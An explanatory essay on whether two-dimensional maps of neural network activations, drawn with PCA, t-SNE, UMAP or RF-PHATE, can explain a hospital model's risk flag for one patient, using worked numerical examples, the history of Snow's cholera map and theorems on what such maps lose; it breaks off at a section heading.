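# Maps of what neural networks store, and whether they explain a decision about a patient

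## A flagged patient and the numbers behind the flag

A neural network is a computer program that learns from examples to turn an input, such as a scan or a patient's record, into an output, such as a diagnosis or a risk score. Between the two, it computes long lists of numbers, and whatever it has learned about a patient has to pass through those lists. People cannot read them directly, because a list may have hundreds or thousands of entries, none of them labeled. Software can, however, flatten many lists into a map, a scatter plot with one dot per patient, where patients with similar lists should ideally sit close together. Whether a doctor can use such a map to find out why a model flagged one particular patient is much less settled.

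In this invented example, Patient A is on a general ward two days after an operation. Overnight, the hospital's model processes A's record (age, pulse, blood tests, nursing notes) and produces a score of 0.82 for the risk of a serious decline within a day. The hospital has set its alarm threshold at 0.5, so A's name turns red on the ward screen. The doctor on duty saw A an hour ago and thought A looked well. The doctor wants to know why the model flagged A and whether to believe the flag.

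The patient is made up, but the situation is ordinary. ASTP (2025), the US government's office for health information technology, reported that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI inside their electronic records in 2024. Its definition of predictive AI covers any statistical or machine-learning method that classifies people or gives them a risk score, so many of these models will be simpler than a neural network. Most hospitals said they had evaluated models for accuracy and bias, but fewer had done so for all or most of the models they ran. The doctor on A's ward may therefore have no local evidence of how well the model works.

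### From a record to a score

A network is made of layers, each containing many small units. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight set during training, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the total. It passes on the resulting number, called its activation. A patient's embedding is the full list of activations that one layer produces for that patient.

Suppose the second-to-last layer has only three units, and A's embedding there is (2, 1, 3). These numbers are A's coordinates in a three-dimensional space, called the layer's activation space, where every other patient also has a position. The distance between two patients is the square root of the sum of the squared differences on each coordinate. Real layers have far more units, so their activation spaces have too many dimensions to picture, but distance is calculated the same way.

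The last step, the readout, turns the embedding into a score. In this example, the readout subtracts the second coordinate from the first and adds 0.5 to get z. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), then converts z to a score between 0 and 1. For A, z is 2 − 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, and the score is 0.82. The example also includes two more invented patients.

| Patient | Embedding | z | Score | Distance from A |
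|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1, 3) | 1.5 | 0.82 | 0 |
| B | (2, 1, 9) | 1.5 | 0.82 | 6 |
| C | (1, 2, 3) | −0.5 | 0.38 | 1.4 |

Patient B is more than four times as far from patient A as patient C is, yet B gets exactly the same score as A. C is close to A but doesn't set off the alarm. The distance between two patients therefore doesn't determine whether they get the same decision.

This is because the readout responds to movement along only one direction, in which the first coordinate rises as the second falls. Moving A's embedding about 1.1 units the opposite way would lower the score to 0.5, the alarm's threshold. Moving it any distance along the third coordinate would not change the score. The same holds in larger layers. If a readout of this kind computes one score from a thousand activations, an embedding can move in 999 independent directions without changing the score.

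Suppose someone plots the three patients on a single line using the third coordinate, the one on which they differ most. A and C land on the same spot, and B sits far away. A doctor would conclude that A and C are alike and B is different, which is the reverse of what matters for the flag. The plot accurately shows the largest difference in the data, but the readout doesn't use that coordinate.

The example is contrived. A trained network will usually give most coordinates at least some weight, and training to predict an outcome favors separating patients with different outcomes, so closeness and similar scores may well go together to some extent. But that has to be measured in each network and can't be assumed from the look of a plot.

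The formula "first coordinate minus second, plus 0.5" completely and exactly describes how the readout arrived at 0.82, but it is useless to the doctor. The first coordinate is a blend of everything the earlier layers did to the record, not a clinical measurement like lactate level or breathing rate. Before the arithmetic can count as a reason, someone has to find out what the two coordinates track in actual patients.

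### The cholera map

Zhigang Yao recently argued that geometry could help with this. He is an associate professor of statistics and data science at the National University of Singapore and works on finding simple structure in data with very many variables. His opinion article in The Straits Times, *What a cholera map can teach us about trusting AI* (2026), opens in Soho in late August 1854, when cholera killed hundreds of Londoners within days. Many people blamed foul air, but the physician John Snow suspected contaminated water and marked the deaths and the public pumps on a street map. For medical AI, the article proposes that geometry could help turn an opaque score into questions that humans can investigate.

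A longer essay by Yao followed in October, Sina's *AI需要一张脸，数据科学需要一条曲线* (2026), whose title means "AI needs a face, data science needs a curve". The face refers to a 1973 proposal by the statistician Herman Chernoff to draw each row of a data table as a cartoon face. The size of the eyes might stand for blood pressure and the curve of the mouth for cholesterol, so that an unusual patient would stand out at a glance. Yao wants AI systems to put complex information into forms that people can similarly perceive, compare and question. Yao acknowledges that the choice of variable for the mouth is arbitrary, and that a face can look cheerful or miserable for reasons unconnected with the data. Yao also warns that an attractive flat picture can separate two groups without showing where the original structure lies or how it bends.

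One of Yao's illustrations is a photograph of flies around a doughnut. If you keep only the flies' coordinates, they form a ring. The ring is a good hint that something sits in the middle, but it does not prove what drew the flies there.

*The Latent Space Hypothesis* (2025) says medicine is on the verge of discovering a hidden mathematical structure beneath the signals that each specialty reads separately, and compares this discovery to Newton's ellipses and Mendeleev's periodic table.

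These proposals involve two kinds of geometry that are easy to confuse. In *Manifold fitting reveals metabolomic heterogeneity and disease associations in UK Biobank populations* (2025), Li, Lin and colleagues, including Yao, looked for a curved surface underlying metabolic measurements from participants in a large British health study. The points there are people's biomarkers, so a shape among them would be a fact about people, whereas a shape in activation space is a fact about what a network does with its input. A shape in activation space may reflect a disease or something else the network detected in the records.

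Brody, Rip and colleagues (2000), in *Map-making and myth-making in Broad Street*, went back to the record and found that the order of events differed from the popular story of Snow's map. The popular story would be a strong argument for maps, because in it Snow plots the deaths, sees them cluster around the pump in Broad Street and concludes from this that water carries cholera.

Snow had believed since 1849 that cholera was a disease of the gut, which people caught by swallowing something, often in water contaminated with sewage. When the outbreak hit Soho, he was in the middle of a much larger study in south London, comparing deaths among the customers of two water companies, one that drew dirty water from the Thames and one that had moved its intake upstream. So he went straight to the pumps. On 5 September he obtained a list of 83 local deaths, then asked where the dead had got their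 water. He presented his findings to parish officials on 7 September, and the handle of the Broad Street pump was removed the next day. He first exhibited a map of the deaths on 4 December.

All three inquiries into the outbreak used maps, and Snow's was not the most complete (Paneth, Vinten-Johansen, Brody and colleagues, 1998). Edmund Cooper, an engineer for the sewer commission, had mapped 316 deaths by late September to find out whether they clustered around the sewer vents. He concluded that they did not, and apparently never noticed the concentration around the pump. A committee of the national Board of Health had a more detailed map than Snow's and blamed the air. Edmund Parkes, a respected authority on cholera, studied Snow's map and saw deaths thinning out in a rough circle around Broad Street, which looked to him like something spreading through the atmosphere. He added that the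 district had so many pumps that any outbreak would probably have had one nearby.

Brody and colleagues conclude that the map illustrated a deduction Snow had already made. Koch and Denike (2010), in *Essential, Illustrative, or … Just Propaganda?*, strongly object that the map was central evidence, because Snow's whole argument about Broad Street tied deaths to their distance from a suspected source. Yet they too describe its purpose as "hypothesis testing" and reject the label "hypothesis generating", so both groups agree that Snow had the idea before he made the map.

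Koch and Denike argue that Snow's map failed to persuade people because of how he handled the data. He gave no death rates, and a street with ten times the residents would be expected to have ten times the deaths. Using house counts from the period and assuming ten people to a house, they calculated about 149 deaths per 1,000 residents in the area served by the Broad Street pump. The rate was below 30 in every neighbouring pump area for which they could calculate one. They did the counting and tracing by hand in a few days. Snow's map was sound, but it could not rule out the rival explanations without a calculation like this.

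For the doctor on A's ward, the most instructive part of the story may be the ten deaths among people who lived clearly nearer to another pump. Snow made inquiries, and in five cases the families said they always sent to Broad Street because they preferred the water. Three more of the dead were children who went to school near the Broad Street pump. Going by the street map alone would have linked these eight deaths to the wrong pump, and Snow corrected this by asking about each case. Patient C is very close to A but has a very different score, so relying on their closeness could mislead the doctor in the same way.

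Snow also had an advantage over anyone mapping a network, because the streets of Soho are more or less flat and a paper map of them loses very little. An activation space with a thousand dimensions is harder to show on paper.

### Inspecting a model and explaining a decision

When the doctor asks "why this patient?", the question is about one score. Much of the research on maps is about the broader question of what a network has learned across thousands of patients. Researchers may be able to answer either question without being able to answer the other.

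Suppose an engineer finds that the third coordinate in the invented model's embedding records which of two scanners took a patient's images. This would be important if another readout used the same embedding, but it would be irrelevant to A, because the third coordinate adds nothing to A's score. A comparison with C accounts for A's flag precisely, since lowering the first coordinate by one and raising the second by one reduces the score from 0.82 to 0.38. But if nobody knows what those two coordinates track, the comparison doesn't show the hospital whether its model responds to illness or to some accident of record-keeping.

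*Self-explaining artificial intelligence for the classification of B cell non-Hodgkin lymphoma* (Thrun, Ultsch and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a diagnostic system on 19,493 blood samples, using flow cytometry, a laboratory technique that measures markers on individual cells. An analysis of the samples' structure clearly separated healthy people from those with some blood cancers, such as hairy cell leukaemia, but other lymphomas overlapped on the available markers. This description of the whole collection is of little help to a patient whose sample falls in the overlap, so the system also reports how far to trust each classification. It did better than a comparison neural network on the predictions it classed as confident, though those cases may also have been easier.

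A trust report of this kind addresses the doctor's other question, whether to believe the flag. An explanation alone can't settle that, because the reasons given for a prediction can be easy to understand even when the prediction is wrong. If 0.82 is meant as a probability, about 82 of every 100 patients with that score should later decline, and only a record of what happened to such patients can show whether they do.

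### Four questions to ask of a map

Suppose the hospital gives the doctor a map with patient A's dot highlighted in a cluster of patients who later became very ill. The map can count as an explanation of the flag only if four questions about it have satisfactory answers.

1. **Is the map true to the embeddings?** Dots that touch on the page may belong to patients who lie far apart in activation space, and a gap on the page may correspond to no gap at all. Mathematicians can prove some limits on what a flat picture keeps. Beyond that, researchers have to measure the damage, preferably on data whose real structure they already know.

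2. **Does the network use what the map shows?** The line drawing of A, B and C displayed a real difference between patients that had no effect on any score. Looking harder at the drawing would never have revealed this. Someone has to change the activations on purpose and see whether the output moves.

3. **Does it account for this patient's score?** A pattern may matter to the network in general and contribute nothing in A's case, much as the nearest pump explained most of the deaths in Soho and misled about eight of them. An answer for A needs a comparison: what would have had to be different for the alarm to stay silent?

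4. **Does it help the person who must decide?** Even a correct explanation may leave the doctor's judgement no better than before, and a persuasive picture can lend credit to a flag that deserves none. Only experiments with clinicians can find that out.

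## How a map is drawn from a network's activations

Making and reading a map that includes patient A takes five steps. An analyst picks one layer of the network. The analyst then runs many patients' records through the network and saves the embedding that the layer gives each patient. A reduction method turns each embedding into two numbers, which set the position of that patient's dot. Plotting software colours the dots by some label, such as whether the patient later declined. Finally, a person tries to draw a conclusion from the picture. Most of these steps involve choices that can change which patients end up next to A.

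*Deep learning unlocks the true potential of organ donation after circulatory death* follows this procedure with a network that predicts how soon potential organ donors will die. The network condenses each patient's clinical history into a long vector. The researchers reduced the vectors to two dimensions with PHATE, a method that uses random walks between similar patients, and coloured each patient's dot by time to death. They recoloured the dots by various clinical variables to explore how those variables relate to time to death.

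### Layer, patients and colours

In the invented model's second-to-last layer, A is much closer to C than to B. The next step reduces each patient to a single number, z, and a map of z would put A exactly on top of B. Both maps would be accurate, but they show the patients at different stages of the same calculation. Early layers tend to stay close to the raw record. Maps of late layers often look better sorted by outcome, partly because they are nearly plots of the score.

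The choice of patients also affects the map, because the methods below position each dot relative to the others. If the hospital adds a thousand patients from a children's ward, A's dot may move even though nothing about A has changed.

The choice of colouring determines which patterns a viewer can notice, although it doesn't move the dots. Coda, Arias-Castro and Mishne (2025) note in *Cluster and then Embed* that people commonly colour maps of a network's hidden layers by each input's class. A map that looks neatly sorted by outcome might look just as neatly sorted by hospital or scanner, but a viewer would have to recolour it to find out. Colouring the dots by the network's score is close to circular for a late layer, because the network computes the score from those same activations.

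### PCA

Principal component analysis (PCA), which dates from the early twentieth century, is the oldest of the three main methods and the easiest to check by hand. In *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) report that the earliest two-dimensional PCA plot they could find is from 1960 and shows the shell measurements of 48 turtles.

PCA starts by subtracting the average patient from every embedding. It then calculates the covariance of every pair of coordinates, which is positive if the two tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. A coordinate's covariance with itself is its variance, a measure of how widely it spreads. For A (2, 1, 3), B (2, 1, 9) and C (1, 2, 3), the covariances are:

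| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.33 | −0.33 | 1 |
| Second | −0.33 | 0.33 | −1 |
| Third | 1 | −1 | 12 |

The first principal component is the direction in which the patients are most spread out. The second is the direction of greatest spread at right angles to the first, and so on. The components are the eigenvectors of this table, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its component. Here the first component is about (0.09, −0.09, 0.99), so it lies almost entirely along the third coordinate. It accounts for 12.17 of the total variance of 12.67, or 96%.

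On a plot of this component alone, A is at −1.93, C at −2.10 and B at 4.03. The plot is misleading in almost the same way as the earlier plot of the third coordinate, even though this component keeps 96% of the variance.

Adding the second component helps only partly. Three points always lie in a plane, so the two-component plot reproduces all the distances exactly. The second axis separates A (0.71) from C (−0.69), but B falls at −0.02, about halfway between them, even though it has the same score as A. Neither axis matches the direction that the readout uses.

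A routine scaling choice can reverse which patients appear close together. Analysts often divide each coordinate by its standard deviation before running PCA, so that a coordinate can't dominate just because its numbers are large. For these three patients, rescaling changes the first component to (0.63, −0.63, 0.46), which accounts for 79% of the variance. A is now at 0.46, B at 1.26 and C at −1.72, so A is closer to B than to C. The rescaled plot happens to suit this readout better, but an analyst couldn't tell that from the two plots alone.

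PCA has the advantage that each axis is a fixed weighted sum of activations, so anyone can look up what moving to the right means in terms of the layer's units. According to de Bodt and colleagues, analysts also use PCA to reduce the data to between 10 and 100 dimensions before applying another method. This step may discard a low-variance direction that the readout depends on, and no later method can recover it.

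### t-SNE

PCA is poor at showing many separate groups at once because a flat page has too little room. Eleven points can all be equally far from one another in ten dimensions, but only three can on a page. Coda and colleagues generated ten well-separated, equally distant clusters in ten dimensions, and the clusters overlapped heavily in the PCA plot.

Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton published t-SNE in 2008 to deal with this crowding. The name is short for t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding. Instead of copying distances, the method tries to keep each patient's neighbours nearby. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, set out its formulas. The first gives the affinity of patient i for patient j, where d(i,j) is their distance in activation space:

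p(j|i) = exp(−d(i,j)² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−d(i,k)² / 2σᵢ²)

The sum runs over every patient k other than i, so i's affinities add up to 1. The scale σᵢ works like a ruler that belongs to patient i alone. The analyst chooses one number for the whole map, the perplexity, which is roughly how many neighbours each patient should effectively have. The software then adjusts every patient's σᵢ until

−Σⱼ p(j|i) log₂ p(j|i) = log₂(perplexity)

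σᵢ is small in dense regions and large in sparse ones. Software often sets the perplexity to 30 by default, but with only three patients it has to be below 2. At a perplexity of 1.5, σ for A is about 3.06. The squared distance from A to C is 2 and from A to B is 36, so the two exponentials are 0.90 and 0.15. Dividing each by their sum gives A an affinity of 0.86 for C and 0.14 for B.

A is 6 units from B and C is 6.16, a difference of less than 3%. But at this perplexity, every patient here must have the same unequal split of affinities, so the software shrinks B's scale to 0.74, which gives B an affinity of 0.86 for A and only 0.14 for C.

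t-SNE next averages the two directions, with n standing for the number of patients:

p(i,j) = [p(j|i) + p(i|j)] / 2n

It also calculates an affinity for every pair of dots on the page, from their distance D(i,j) there:

q(i,j) = [1 / (1 + D(i,j)²)] / Σ [1 / (1 + D(k,l)²)]

This sum runs over all pairs of different dots, in both orders. The function 1/(1 + D²) has a heavy tail, meaning that it shrinks slowly with distance. At D = 3 it is 0.1, while the bell-shaped curve exp(−D²) is about 0.0001. Dots can therefore be well apart on the page and still match a moderate affinity, which frees up room.

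Finally, t-SNE moves the dots to make the q's resemble the p's. It measures the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL = Σ p(i,j) log[p(i,j) / q(i,j)]

A large p with a small q adds a lot to this total, so the method heavily penalises placing neighbours far apart. It gives a smaller penalty for placing points that are not neighbours close together.

Two possible drawings of A, B and C are easy to compare. One copies the true distances exactly. The other puts the three dots on a line, with A between the other two, 2 units from C and 3 units from B.

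| Pair | True distance | p | q, exact copy | q, dots on a line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 1.41 | 0.287 | 0.432 | 0.295 |
| A and B | 6 | 0.167 | 0.035 | 0.148 |
| B and C | 6.16 | 0.047 | 0.033 | 0.057 |

The exact copy has a divergence of 0.32, and enlarging or shrinking it can't bring that below about 0.07. The line has a divergence of less than 0.01, so it is the better drawing by t-SNE's measure, even though it places B only one and a half times as far from A as C is, when the true ratio is more than four. Three patients are far too few for a sensible t-SNE map, and a perplexity of 1.5 is extreme. But every t-SNE map uses a separate distance scale for each patient, so equal distances in different parts of the page can represent different true distances.

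The software starts from one arrangement and improves it in small steps until it settles. Many arrangements can be stable, so the starting point affects the result. Coda and colleagues warn that with a random start, the relative positions of clusters mean nothing. A common remedy is to start from the PCA plot.

### UMAP

Leland McInnes and colleagues introduced UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection) in 2018. They justified it with ideas from algebraic topology, a branch of mathematics concerned with shape, but the procedure is fairly simple. *On UMAP's true loss function* (Damrich and Hamprecht, 2021) examines it line by line.

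UMAP first links each patient to their k nearest neighbours. The link from i to j gets the weight

μ(i→j) = exp(−[d(i,j) − d(i, nearest)] / σᵢ)

where the software sets σᵢ so that patient i's k weights add up to log₂ k. Everyone outside the k neighbours gets zero. Since the formula subtracts the distance to the nearest neighbour, that neighbour always gets a weight of 1, however far away they are. UMAP then merges the two directions into one weight:

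μ(i,j) = μ(i→j) + μ(j→i) − μ(i→j) × μ(j→i)

With k = 2, the link between A and C has a weight of 1. The link between A and B is more than four times as long but also has a weight of 1, because A is B's nearest neighbour. The link between B and C has a weight of 0.

On the page, UMAP gives two dots at distance D a similarity ν = 1/(1 + aD^(2b)), where a and b are settings. According to its published objective, it then minimises a sum over all pairs, to which each pair contributes in proportion to

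−μ log ν − (1 − μ) log(1 − ν)

The first term pulls linked dots together, and the second pushes unlinked dots apart. If UMAP really minimised this sum, it would make the similarities on the page match the weights as closely as possible.

It doesn't, because calculating the push between every pair would take too long. The software instead picks a link at random, with heavier links more likely, and pulls its two dots together. It then picks m other dots at random and pushes the first dot away from them, a shortcut known as negative sampling. Damrich and Hamprecht worked out what this procedure minimises on average, after a small adjustment that made no qualitative difference to the maps. The pull has the intended strength, but the push has a weight of

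(dᵢ + dⱼ)m / 2n

instead of 1 − μ, where dᵢ is the total weight of patient i's links, typically close to log₂ k. For 10,000 patients with k = 15 and m = 5, this comes to about 0.002. The published objective would give nearly every pair a weight of 1, so the real push is roughly 500 times weaker. It also weakens further as the collection grows.

Because UMAP pushes points apart so weakly, the exact link weights hardly matter, and the map in effect reproduces only which points are linked. To test this, Damrich and Hamprecht inverted the non-zero weights in data on cells from a small worm, making strong links weak and weak links strong. They judged the resulting map qualitatively similar, if not better.

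They also gave UMAP 1,000 points scattered evenly over a flat ring, which needed no reduction, and started it from the correct layout. UMAP still squeezed the ring's band nearly to a thin line. This map scored worse on UMAP's published objective than an arrangement with all the points far apart. In the worm data, one cell type spread out in two directions on a PCA plot but became almost a line on the UMAP map. So if a UMAP map of patients shows a thin strand from mild to severe illness, the method may have made it thin.

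### One range of maps

The link between the two methods is easier to see after splitting t-SNE's objective into two parts. Apart from a constant, the Kullback–Leibler divergence equals

Σ p(i,j) log(1 + D(i,j)²) + log Σ 1 / (1 + D(i,j)²)

The first part gets smaller as neighbours move together, and the second gets smaller as all the dots spread out. Multiplying the first part by a number greater than 1, called the exaggeration factor, strengthens the pull between neighbours. t-SNE software normally does this only at the start of a run, to help groups form. Coda and colleagues caution that when the data are only weakly clustered, this phase must stop early or it can create false clusters.

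They also describe work by Böhm and colleagues, who varied the factor and got a continuous range of maps. At the low end, t-SNE draws more separate islands and keeps more of each point's nearest neighbours. With more pull, the maps come to resemble UMAP's, and with more still they approach those of Laplacian eigenmaps, an older method that emphasises connections between groups. Choosing between t-SNE and UMAP therefore largely means choosing a balance of pull and push. If patients' conditions shade gradually into one another, the same embeddings may show islands at one setting and bridges at another. An analyst who sees only one of these maps shouldn't conclude much from its islands or bridges.

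UMAP has a reputation for preserving the overall arrangement of groups better than t-SNE. Damrich and Hamprecht cite Kobak and Linderman, who attribute this to UMAP's more informative starting arrangement and found that t-SNE captured more of the overall layout when it started in a similar way.

Interactive viewers let analysts try out such choices. The Embedding Projector, part of Google's TensorBoard software, was one of the first practical ones and offered PCA, t-SNE and UMAP plots with coloured labels. EmbeddingVis later let users compare models side by side, and WizMap handled millions of points. *t-viSNE* (Chatzimparmpas, Martins and Kerren, 2020) is designed specifically for t-SNE and lets users compare parameter settings and check how well different regions of a map preserve the points' original neighbours.

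### Maps that use the labels

None of these methods requires data on which patients later declined. They show whatever structure dominates the embeddings, which may have little to do with the analyst's question. In *InfoCIR*, Dravilas, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026) had this problem with CLIP, a network that places images and text in a shared space. Their UMAP map grouped pictures by artistic style instead of subject.

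One response is to give the method the labels. UMAP's software has an option for this, which umap-learn's *UMAP for Supervised Dimension Reduction and Metric Learning* demonstrates on pictures of clothing after an ordinary map left coats, shirts and pullovers overlapping. But Rhodes, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Visualization for Data Exploration*, object that many methods of this kind build the labels directly into the objective and so exaggerate the gaps between classes. They proposed RF-PHATE, which uses the labels less directly:

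1. Train a random forest, a large collection of decision trees, to predict the label from the data.
2. For each pair of patients, find the share of trees in which both end up in the same final branch, considering patients held out of a tree's training. If that happens in 300 trees out of 500, the pair's proximity is 0.6.
3. Divide each patient's proximities by their total, which gives the probabilities of stepping from that patient to each other one in a random walk. Then calculate where a walk of several steps would lead.
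4. Take the logarithms of those probabilities and measure how far apart two patients' lists of logarithms are.
5. Place the dots so that distances on the page match these distances as closely as possible.

Two patients can be close under this measure even if they differ greatly in variables that don't help predict the label. When the forest was trained to predict survival from *Titanic* passenger records, it relied most on sex and ticket class. One cluster on the map contained women from first and second class, most of whom had survived, and another contained men from second and third class, most of whom had died. A small cluster between them contained only boys from second class, all of whom had survived. A method that only pushed survivors away from the dead would probably not have shown these boys as a separate group.

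*Gaining Biological Insights through Supervised Data Visualization*, the full paper by Rhodes, Aumon and colleagues, appeared in *Nature Computational Science* in June 2026. It applies RF-PHATE to clinical and imaging records of people with multiple sclerosis and reports a subgroup with a non-benign form of the relapsing disease. In *Beyond 3-D*, Utah State University's article on the work, Muffoletto describes this as evidence for a subtype that researchers already suspected. A subgroup among patients who share a label would be more informative than a gap between labels, because the method is not directly set up to produce one. The subgroup would still need to be confirmed in other patients.

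A gap between the labelled groups is weak evidence, because the method is designed to find one. Bevilacqua and Bro (2020) demonstrated the problem in *Can We Trust Score Plots?* using partial least squares, an older supervised method common in studies of blood chemistry. They simulated samples with 360 measurements each, only ten of which carried any information about the class. They fitted the method to 40 samples, and the plot of those samples seemed to show perfect separation. When they applied the same model to 1,960 new samples, the two classes overlapped heavily.

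Bevilacqua and Bro repeated the exercise with 838 blood samples from women who were healthy at the time, half of whom were diagnosed with cancer within five years. One version of the method separated the two groups almost perfectly on the 240 samples used for fitting, but not on the rest. They had kept the fitting set small to provoke this failure. The original study used a much larger one and didn't have the problem. Hospitals with only a few hundred labelled patients face the same risk.

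*From Samples to Insights into Metabolism* warns that methods of this family can even separate classes in random data. One check is to shuffle the labels many times and redraw the map each time. If the shuffled labels separate about as well as the real ones, the separation is not evidence that the classes differ. Bevilacqua and Bro recommend another check, which is to plot each sample using a model fitted without it.

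A network trained on labels may separate its training patients by outcome simply because it has memorised their outcomes. A t-SNE map of those patients' embeddings will show that separation, even though t-SNE does not use the labels. It is safer to map patients the network was not trained on.

### Adding patient A to a finished map

The hospital probably drew its map months before the doctor's patient arrived last night. With PCA, the analyst can add a new patient with one line of arithmetic, without moving the other dots. If patient D has the embedding (1, 1, 6), the analyst subtracts the old average, multiplies by the first component and gets 0.96.

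Standard t-SNE, which de Bodt and colleagues call a non-parametric method, has no such formula. It produces positions only for the patients it was given. To include A, the analyst has to rerun it with A in the collection. That changes the affinities and may rearrange the other dots, so the doctor can't simply compare tonight's map with last week's.

A parametric method instead learns a function from embeddings to positions. In parametric versions of UMAP, for example, a second neural network learns to place the dots. That network can place A in an instant, but it can also make mistakes of its own. Ordinary UMAP software offers a compromise by fitting new points in around the existing ones.

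Supervised maps pose a further problem because nobody knows A's label yet. RF-PHATE originally had no function for placing unseen cases. Aumon, Ni and colleagues (2025) set out to add one in *Random Forest Autoencoders for Guided Representation Learning* by training a neural network alongside the forest. Placing the dot is easier than knowing whether it belongs there, since even a patient unlike anyone in the original collection will get a position. *Metric Learning with UMAP* added new clothing pictures to a finished supervised map, and the clusters stayed well apart. But some shirts, coats and pullovers landed in the wrong cluster, where their position gave little hint that they didn't belong.

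## What proofs show a flat map must lose

An analyst can fix some faults in a map by changing a setting or starting the software from a better arrangement. Others can't be fixed, because at most three dots on a page can all be equally far from one another. If three dots are each one centimetre from the other two, the only spot equally far from all three is the middle of the triangle, which is 0.58 centimetres from each.

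A space of d dimensions can hold at most d + 1 points that are all the same distance from each other. This limit matters for embeddings because points in many dimensions are often nearly equidistant. For example, if you scatter points at random over a sphere of radius 1 in 1,000 dimensions, about two thirds of all pairs will be between 1.39 and 1.44 apart.

*Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE* (Li and Mossel, 2026) proves, mostly by counting, a limit on every possible map of such points. If a square map of 10,000 points is divided into 400 smaller squares, at most 400 points can have a square to themselves, so at least 96% share one with another point. Points that share a square look like neighbours, but no two points are close in the data, where even the closest pair should be more than 1.2 apart.

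If all the data points are exactly the same distance apart, the best t-SNE map puts every dot on the same spot. Equal distances give every pair the same affinity, and a flat map of more than three dots can match that only by making all the distances zero. Li and Mossel prove a similar collapse for random points on a high-dimensional sphere, assuming the same fixed scale σ for every point. Real software adjusts σ to reach the chosen perplexity, which magnifies tiny differences in distance. In their 20-dimensional test, the dots first collapsed and then spread out, but many ended up beside dots that were not close to them in the data.

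Extra dimensions help, but it takes a lot of them. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees that n points fit into k dimensions with every squared distance changed by at most a fraction ε, in the version given by Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025), in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, if ε is at most 0.5 and

k ≥ 12 ln(n) / ε²

The original number of dimensions doesn't appear in the formula. For 10,000 patients and an error of up to 50%, k is 443. For an error of up to 10%, it is 11,053, which is more dimensions than many layers have. A map on a page needs an easier goal than keeping distances, such as keeping clusters apart or neighbours together.

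### Clusters that are guaranteed to show

A flat map can still keep the dots of a cluster together. Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, analysed the early phase of t-SNE, when the software exaggerates the pull between neighbours. They proved that the dots of a well-separated cluster contract exponentially fast into a small ball. They also argued that two clusters are extremely unlikely to land on the same spot, but did not guarantee it.

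Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018), in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization*, closed that gap. They call a cluster fully visible if any two of its dots are at most half as far from each other as they are from any dot outside it. With high probability, t-SNE makes every cluster visible if the data meet three conditions:

- Within a cluster, distances are all fairly similar. A number γ measures how much they may vary.
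- Every squared distance between two clusters is at least 1 + γ ln(n) times the typical squared distance within either. With 10,000 patients and γ = 0.1, patients in different clusters must be about 1.4 times as far apart as patients in the same one.
- No cluster has less than a tenth of the average number of members. If 10,000 patients fall into ten groups, the guarantee doesn't cover a rare disease with 40 patients.

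These conditions are weaker than they may look. A round, bell-shaped cloud of points in 10,000 dimensions has a radius of about 100. Ignoring constants and logarithms, Arora and colleagues require the centres of two such clouds to be only about 10 apart, whereas a random projection onto a page would require about 100.

However, both proofs cover only the exaggeration phase, and they assume a much stronger pull than software normally uses on large collections. A map can also show the right clusters but place the wrong points next to each other within them. Li and Mossel sampled 1,000 points from two opposite caps of a 20-dimensional sphere. t-SNE drew the caps as two clean clusters, but the arrangement of the dots inside each cluster reflected almost nothing about the data. If patient A were in one of those clusters, the doctor could trust that A belonged there, but not that the dots closest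 to A were the most similar patients.

Another problem is that these theorems prove that clusters in the data will appear on the map. The doctor has only the map and wants to know whether the clusters it shows are in the data.

### One picture, many data sets

Bergam and colleagues proved that a t-SNE map can't settle how strong the clusters in the data are. Their key step is short. Suppose you add the same constant C to the squared distance between every pair of patients. In the formula for t-SNE's affinities, each exponential becomes

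exp(−[d² + C] / 2σ²) = exp(−C / 2σ²) × exp(−d² / 2σ²)

The factor exp(−C / 2σ²) is the same for all of a patient's neighbours, so it cancels from the numerator and every term of the denominator. The affinities don't change, so neither does the σ that produces the chosen perplexity. Since t-SNE uses the data only through the affinities, it draws the same map from the same starting arrangement.

For example, take a patient with one neighbour in the same cluster and one in another cluster, at squared distances of 1 and 9, and let C be 100:

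| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distances | 1 and 9 | 101 and 109 |
| Distances | 1 and 3 | 10.05 and 10.44 |
| Ratio of distances | 3 | 1.04 |
| Affinities at σ = 2 | 0.73 and 0.27 | 0.73 and 0.27 |

Before the change, the patient in the other cluster was three times as far away. Afterwards the two are almost equally far away, but the map is identical.

Adding one coordinate per patient, equal to √50 for that patient and 0 for everyone else, produces data with these new distances. Any two patients then differ by √50 on two of the new coordinates, which adds 50 + 50 = 100 to their squared distance.

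Bergam and colleagues measure separation with the silhouette score, which compares a point's average distance to its own cluster with its average distance to the nearest other cluster. A score near 1 means strong separation, and one near 0 means hardly any. In the example above, the score falls from 0.67 to 0.04. They prove that for any clustered data set, there is another with the same t-SNE maps and a silhouette score as close to 0 as you like. They built such a data set from measurements of 2,638 blood cells, and its map was essentially indistinguishable from the original data's map.

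Adding a constant to every squared distance doesn't change the order of anyone's neighbours, so A's nearest neighbour stays the same. But the map can't show how much nearer that neighbour is than everyone else. Cancelling the constant can be useful, because random noise spread over many coordinates adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance, and t-SNE can then recover the clusters underneath it. An impostor dataset that gives exactly the same map may also need as many as n − 1 dimensions, so for 10,000 patients it might not fit in a layer with 1,000 units. Running PCA first also breaks the exact match, although in Bergam and colleagues' experiments, data with very different separation still gave similar maps.

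This is consistent with Linderman and Steinerberger's suggestion that, with the right settings, the map has as many clusters as the data. They define a cluster by its affinities, which the added constant does not change.

### Small changes, large effects

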